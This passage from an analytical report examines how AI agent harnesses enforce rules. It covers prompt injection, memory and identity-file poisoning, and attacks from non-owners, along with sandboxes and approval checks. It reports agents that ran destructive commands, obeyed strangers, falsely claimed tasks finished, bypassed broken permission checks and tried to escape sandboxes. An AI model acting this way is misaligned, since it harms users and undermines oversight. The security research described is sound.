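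In a harder version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal and 10 more after it should have switched. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of 0 within 10 quarters. The others mostly invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. A coding agent might similarly follow a default in the files it writes but leave its predecessor's violations in place.

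As with ordinary drift, how well a model followed the instruction hierarchy poorly predicted whether it would inherit drift. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had favored opposite sides in direct conflicts, yet both inherited drift from GPT-4o mini. The two GPT-5 models, which had sided with the system prompt in every run, also resisted inherited drift best.

Clearer wording helped in at least one case. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated that the whole budget, including money already invested, had to serve the goal. The equivalent in a default prompt would be an instruction to check and correct earlier work as well as follow the rule from now on.

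Each test had 10 runs, but every run in the first takeover test continued the same GPT-4o mini history. Inheritance was also weaker in a second setting, where agents ordered a hospital queue by insurance status while under pressure to put the sickest patients first instead. There, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after a similar takeover. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

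### Can a reviewer restore a lost rule?

A reviewer can check only the rules it receives. The reviewer in Huyut's simulated bank reduced violations when it had the full manual, but a reviewer at the end of a chain may get the same damaged summary as the other agents.

Sun and colleagues compared repairing a handover with making the next agent more careful. With 64 damaged handovers, the receiving agents requested a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full requirement reduced this to zero. Telling the agent to check for visible authorization reduced it to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handovers were still damaged, so a later agent without that instruction could again request a forbidden action. In a related test, a label indicating that work had to stop was enough to prevent every forbidden action, while naming the missing approval without the label left the rate at 73.4%.

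An ordinary program may be a better reviewer than another model when someone can state the rules precisely. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had both check the same decisions by Qwen3-8B, a small model, against the same list of requirements. Across runs that included some deliberate tampering, the program caught 78.7% of the violations and the model caught 59.0%. The program's misses came from errors in the list, which another model had extracted from the user's request, and with a perfect list the program caught every violation.

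Reviewing agents can also be too strict. Shen and colleagues describe a common failure in which a reviewer keeps rejecting acceptable answers until the revisions ruin them. Adding an untrained supervisor to their team of five agents lowered the team's performance, while adding a trained one raised it by 5.34 points.

In the most practical method in these studies, Xu and colleagues had a separate agent read the user's original request and decide which tools it allowed, then checked every tool call against that decision. This reduced unauthorized actions in all six model combinations and lowered task completion by only 1.6 points overall. When each agent instead passed its permissions to the next and could only narrow them, unauthorized actions stopped, but completion fell by up to 36.3 points because agents repeatedly passed on fewer permissions than the task required.

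### Agents from different frameworks

Chains that mix frameworks add another difficulty, because each harness supplies its own defaults, which don't account for what the user was promised elsewhere in the chain. The experiments above mix models but not frameworks with their default prompts intact, so the likely results have to be inferred from the prompts.

Suppose someone asks an OpenClaw agent to find out why a login page is slow, and it passes the job to Codex with the words "The login page is slow." Codex's default favors editing the code, so it will probably do that instead of explaining the cause, and both agents will have followed their instructions.

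Rules that make exceptions for user requests offer less protection in such a chain. Codex may run `git reset --hard` if the user has clearly asked for it, but it normally receives its task as a user message even when another agent wrote it. If the OpenClaw agent writes "reset the repository first", the exception applies even though no person has approved the command. Rules about asking the user also change when nobody is there to answer. In Gemini CLI's non-interactive mode, the agent is instructed to use its best judgment, and agents started by another program often run in that mode.

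Claude Code handles what subagents send back more carefully. It puts a header on each report from its own subagents, stating that any instructions or approvals in the report carry no user authority. This should stop a subagent from inventing permission, but it also means that a real approval has to reach the main agent some other way.

A company that runs every agent in a chain can put the same rule in each prompt and restrict the tools centrally. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement, in which one organization sets each agent's objectives and permissions, from chains that cross organizations. Nobody can edit all the defaults in a chain that crosses organizations. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes keeping constraints as signed records that travel with the work, with a check before any critical action.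 This would work between OpenClaw and Codex only if both read the same kind of record and gave it priority over their own instructions to finish the task.

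## Can outside text override the defaults, and what stops it?

A handover between agents can weaken a rule by accident, but an attacker can also try to cancel one deliberately, because agents read a lot of text that neither their maintainers nor their users wrote. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarize a web page. Hidden text on the page asks for private information, which diverts the agent from the summary if it complies.

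### Why a rule against injection is only text

Some default prompts tell the agent not to obey instructions it finds in web pages, files or tool results. Such rules made up only 0.2% of the text that Patsakis and colleagues classified.

The rule and the attack both reach the model as words in one long input, because a language model has no separate input for text that it may read but must not obey. Training on the instruction hierarchy makes the model more likely to follow the rule, but nothing in the program forces it to. In ordinary software, a well-written program sends a database its command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains.

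Harnesses can at least label outside text as untrusted. Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code that OpenHands puts markers around material from a repository, and Hermes Agent does the same with tool results. The markers make untrusted text easier for the model to recognize, but they don't prevent it from following instructions in that text. Hermes also scans project instruction files for signs of injection and withholds any file that contains them. This check runs before the model reads the file, but it can only catch patterns its developers anticipated.

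### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The security company Gray Swan has run a recurring competition of this kind since late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the competition's scenarios involve harm that is hard to reverse, such as leaked private data, destroyed files and unintended payments.

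Newer models do better. The table lists results developers published in 2026, as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Digital Applied (2026) for Fable 5, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) for GPT-6 Sol.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Limited coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
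| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% |
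| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The rows measure different things, so they don't rank the models. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 95% of the time within 15 attempts and almost always within 200. The actual rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so attacks must have almost never worked in some scenarios and succeeded early in others. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed over many attempts.

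Direct attacks, which the attacker types into the chat, succeed less often than attacks in outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and more often when the attack arrived through a tool. This is a problem for agents because most of what they read comes through tools.

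A defense that stops every attack in a test can still fail against someone who has studied it. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automatic check replaces most approval requests. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack aimed at this particular setup and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Both results can be correct, because the firm's test covered only a fixed set of attacks.

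*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that result, but OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

None of these tests isolates the default prompt. They measure a model together with whatever safeguards surrounded it.

### One-time overrides and lasting changes

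Text on a web page can do serious harm by causing an agent to send one wrong email, but the text is gone when the session ends. It is worse if the text causes the agent to edit a file that is loaded in every session. OpenClaw sends SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md with every request, even after compaction, so a line the agent adds to one of them appears beside the maintainers' defaults in every later session. The edit may not look suspicious, because the default SOUL.md includes an invitation for the agent to revise it.

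Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested lasting changes on a working OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and a computer's files. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing out the owner's passport scan, refunding every recent payment and permanently deleting recent email. In most cases they planted false information or harmful code in one session and made an ordinary-sounding request in another. They tested each model on 88 cases and repeated the whole set five times.

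An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. Any question or delay counted as a defense. The researchers checked the outcomes outside the agent, for example by checking whether an email had reached its destination.

Without tampering, the four models took the harmful action in 24.6% of runs on average. Tampering with memory raised this to 74.4%, with identity files such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md to 64.3%, and with skills to 68.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but its rate still rose from 10.0% to between 33.1% and 55.4%.

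A finer breakdown separates lasting changes from a one-time override and gives the share of runs with a harmful action once the planted material was in place.

| Where the planted material was | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the same conversation | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 40.0% |
| MEMORY.md | 98.3% | 100% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Identity files | 93.1% | 91.5% | 76.2% | 60.8% |
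| A skill's written instructions | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 3.3% |
| A script inside a skill | 100% | 98.6% | 77.1% | 100% |

For Opus 4.6, false information was twice as effective in the memory file as in the conversation. In one example, a false record made a batch of refunds look routine, and the agent issued them without asking for confirmation as it otherwise did. Opus 4.6 almost always ignored out-of-place instructions in a skill's text, but it ran the harmful scripts every time, since better judgment doesn't help when the model never reads a script's contents.

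Agents also accepted most of the planted material. Depending on the model, they accepted 75% to 100% of the false entries for MEMORY.md and 65% to 96% of the changes to identity files. But the test program sent its prompts over Telegram, the channel an owner would use. An agent has more reason to save a message from that channel than text from a web page, so these rates probably overstate how often a stranger's page would succeed. This doesn't affect the rates of harmful action after the material was in place.

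### Agents with and without defensive text

The same study includes the most direct test of defensive text in an agent's files. Wang and colleagues added three kinds of text to the OpenClaw agent running Sonnet 4.5, one at a time, and repeated the attacks. The first was a set of rules in AGENTS.md, which included confirming before acting on outside systems and taking extra care with irreversible actions. The second was a set of notes in MEMORY.md that stated facts, such as that refunds can't be undone. The third was a skill with a checklist to go through before any consequential action.

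| Added text | Nothing planted | Memory attacks | Identity attacks | Skill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Rules in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Checklist, loaded at the start | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |
| Checklist, installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that these defenses are insufficient, and they are right about security, because an agent that gives away credentials in half of the attacks isn't protected. But the rules in AGENTS.md still cut harmful actions by 50% when nothing was planted, by 42% under identity attacks, and by 38% under memory attacks. Under skill attacks, the reduction was only 15%.

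The percentage reductions describe this result better than persistence does. For the AGENTS.md rules under identity attacks, the simple persistence formula gives (26.7 − 49.2) / (26.7 − 13.3), or about −1.7, which suggests that the rules backfired. Comparing against the undefended agent under the same attack gives (85.4 − 49.2) / (26.7 − 13.3), or about 2.7, because the attack created many more harmful actions for the rules to prevent.

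Even when nothing was planted, the undefended agent acted without confirmation in about a quarter of the runs. It presumably had OpenClaw's default cautions, because the researchers appended their rules to the list of "red lines" already in AGENTS.md. Adding those more specific rules reduced the rate to 1.7%.

The checklist may have worked partly because it closely matched the test. One item calls for explicit confirmation of any action based on stored notes or inferred habits, which the memory attacks relied on. The facts in MEMORY.md also closely match the study's harmful outcomes, including those involving passport scans and refunds. Nobody redesigned the attacks to get around the new text, and the study didn't measure whether the three defenses interfered with legitimate work.

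The last two rows contain the same checklist. Installing the skill without loading it did little, because the agent didn't open it on its own, even before the sensitive actions named in the skill's description. Maintainers who move safety guidance from the main prompt into skills to save space could lose most of its effect for the same reason.

In a separate test, an instruction in AGENTS.md told the agent to show its owner any proposed change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. The share of attacks accepted fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average across four models. The share of legitimate updates accepted, such as saving a contact's details, also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to tell good changes from bad ones.

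That interpretation seems too harsh. The instruction required approval for both kinds of change, and the paper describes no reply from the owner, so an agent that was correctly waiting for approval would have counted as blocking the update. In ordinary use, the instruction might add one question per change. Its weaknesses are that owners who get many such questions may stop reading them, and that it is stored in one of the files it protects.

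### Instructions from people other than the owner

Outside instructions can also come from someone talking openly to the agent. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents on virtual machines with their own email accounts and access to Discord, a group chat service. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make something go wrong.

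In the study, an agent's owner is the person who set it up and controls its machine, and everyone else is a non-owner. Across the 11 main cases, agents obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In one case, someone impersonated an owner, and in others, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Some agents also reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. One had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its whole email client without confirming that the information was gone.

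The agents also resisted some attempts. They refused to help fake an email's sender, rejected a manipulation attempt, and recognized a message broadcast to several agents as a policy violation.

The cases show what can happen but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples of failure. The agents had unrestricted command-line access, no limits on tools and permission to edit any of their own files, so they depended almost entirely on their training and prompts to decide whom to obey.

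The instruction hierarchy is little help in telling an owner from a stranger, because both may reach the model as users in the same Discord channel. A display name doesn't prove who is writing. Newer models aren't always more skeptical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

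A harness can check which account sent a message, but the model can't. OpenClaw has an allowlist for direct messages, and the owner approves new contacts before they can talk to the agent. This limits who can give instructions, but an approved contact could still ask for something that only the owner should request.

### How checks outside the model work

The harness runs the model's tool calls, so it can block them. Suppose outside text leads an agent to try to upload a private file. A tool allowlist limits the harness to the tools on the list, so the upload fails if none of them can send files. An approval prompt pauses the call until the user agrees. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, can block the network connection or keep the file out of the agent's reach. Protected settings stop the agent from turning these checks off.

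These checks don't depend on whether the model believed the attacker. OpenClaw's documentation describes its prompt guardrails as advisory and recommends checks of this kind to anyone who needs hard enforcement. It adds that operators can disable the checks by design.

The checks have gaps. An email assistant has to be able to send email, so an allowlist that permits sending also lets it send the wrong message. Approval works only if a person reads the request, and approval fatigue makes that less likely. Allowing a tool by name can also permit far more than the name suggests. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that a single tool call can run any script and affect many files, so the project enforces its policies in the operating system.

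Some harnesses add a second model that judges each action. It can consider context that a fixed rule can't, but it also reads text, so that text might mislead it too. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) tested five such judges, which stopped 93.0% to 98.5% of malicious tool calls from prompt injection and poisoned documents. The attackers in that test couldn't adapt to the judge.

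False alarms are the other difficulty. Ge calculates that if 1 in 100 tool calls were an attack, only 22.7% of the calls blocked by the best judge that runs locally would be real attacks. The rest would be legitimate work, and a user who keeps seeing it blocked will be tempted to switch the judge off.

### What the frameworks ship with

How much of this a user gets by default varies widely. The table is based mainly on the July 2026 releases that Barbaste and colleagues examined, with Claude Code for comparison.

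| Program | Sandbox | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows | Policy rules allow, forbid or ask about each command |
| Gemini CLI | Built in for the same three systems | The default mode asks about each tool call, and the user can approve a tool permanently |
| OpenCode | None | Allows nearly everything inside the project, but asks about other folders, files of secrets and repeated loops |
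| OpenClaw | Optional | Approval steps for some actions, which the operator can disable |
| Claude Code | Optional | An automatic check on most plans since August 2026 |

Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw has a sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues list it as having none, while Ge found in the March 2026 code that it can isolate its work in a Docker container but that this is off by default. OpenClaw's own documentation also describes a sandbox that the operator can enable. Under either account, someone who never changes the settings runs OpenClaw without a sandbox.

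OpenClaw reads more messages from strangers than any other program in the table and often has access to its owner's email, yet it ships with less isolation than Codex. This is because a strict default sandbox would block much of the access to accounts and files that makes a personal agent useful, whereas a coding agent can do most of its job inside one folder.

OpenCode's choice is harder to defend on those grounds because OpenCode is also a coding agent. It parses each command, so a user who permanently allows a particular Git command doesn't allow every Git command. But it has no list of dangerous commands, and it would usually run an injected command without asking the user if the command stays inside the project.

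Pi has no built-in sandbox either. Its maintainers defend this as a security decision, arguing in the documentation that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Users who want isolation can add it through extensions. The argument is reasonable for experts who will set up a container, but most people keep the default setup.

Codex and Hermes both guard against an agent weakening its own limits. Codex keeps its configuration folders read-only even when they are inside a folder the agent may edit. Hermes lets users turn off approvals but still refuses a dozen kinds of catastrophic command, such as erasing the whole disk. It also reads that setting only at startup, so an injected skill can't change it during a session. OpenClaw also protects its approval settings, but this protection doesn't cover SOUL.md or AGENTS.md. The identity attacks in *Your Agent, Their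 Asset* targeted those two files along with IDENTITY.md and USER.md. Blocking the agent from editing any of the four would stop such attacks at the first step, but the agent could then no longer revise its persona or update its notes about its owner.

Published tests don't always reflect these differences. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a 328-case benchmark of attacks through files and other material that lasts between sessions, runs every harness in its most permissive unattended mode. That is a fair way to study agents that run unattended, but it can't measure how much harm approval prompts would have prevented.

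### From prose to configuration

Maintainers seem to be relying more on code. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 releases of eight harnesses and concluded that rules on behavior are moving from the prompt, where the model reads them, to configuration, where the program enforces them. OpenAI removed the rules against making commits and adding unrequested extras from Codex's newest prompts and replaced them with settings that switch features on or off. Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, dropped its "Never Commit" rule.

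These examples only partly support the conclusion. Mistral rebuilt its prompt around a seven-level order of precedence for instructions, and that order is also written in prose. The text on permissions and hard-to-reverse operations did not shrink in any of the five agents that Paixão and colleagues tracked.

The new enforcement is better evidence. Barbaste and colleagues counted two layers of protection in Codex in April and four in July. One addition is a second model that reviews commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. It refuses a command if it doesn't reach a clear verdict. Codex also lets a company set limits that employees can't loosen in their own settings. So far, the maintainers appear to be adding code around their prompt rules more than replacing those rules.

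### Are prompt rules a security control?

Ge classifies the limits in SOUL.md as soft constraints, because they work only through the model's interpretation, and argues that robust enforcement needs checks in the code that runs the tools. The attack results support this view. An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a line in the prompt that stops 40% of attacks, or even 98%, doesn't make it safe to give an unattended agent the password to a bank account.

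Most agents aren't under attack most of the time, but they still delete the wrong files. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, rules in AGENTS.md halved harmful actions when no attacker had planted anything. The safety line in *Mind the GAP* cut forbidden tool calls by 15 to 42 percentage points. Anthropic similarly reports that safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with no system prompt.

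*AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 Anthropic report that found a larger effect. Claude models tried to escape their sandboxes in up to 32% of test scenarios, and explicit guardrails reduced the attempts by 68% to 96%. The summary doesn't specify whether the guardrails were part of a prompt, so the result is weaker evidence for prompt rules than it first appears.

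Code also can't make every decision. A program can block all email to outside addresses, but it can't easily tell whether a reply to a client reveals too much. Rules about tone, discretion and what counts as an ambiguous request have to stay in the prompt, because only the model can apply them. Limits that can be stated exactly, such as which folder the agent may write to or how much it may spend, belong in code.

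Enforcement sometimes fails too, and then the model's own restraint matters. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around a broken permission check or started subagents with the checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The model did this to finish its user's task, with no attacker involved. An outside tester also saw it use a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its limits. Maintainers could cover failed permission checks, which the checks themselves can't do, by adding one sentence to the default prompt that tells the model to stop and report the failure.
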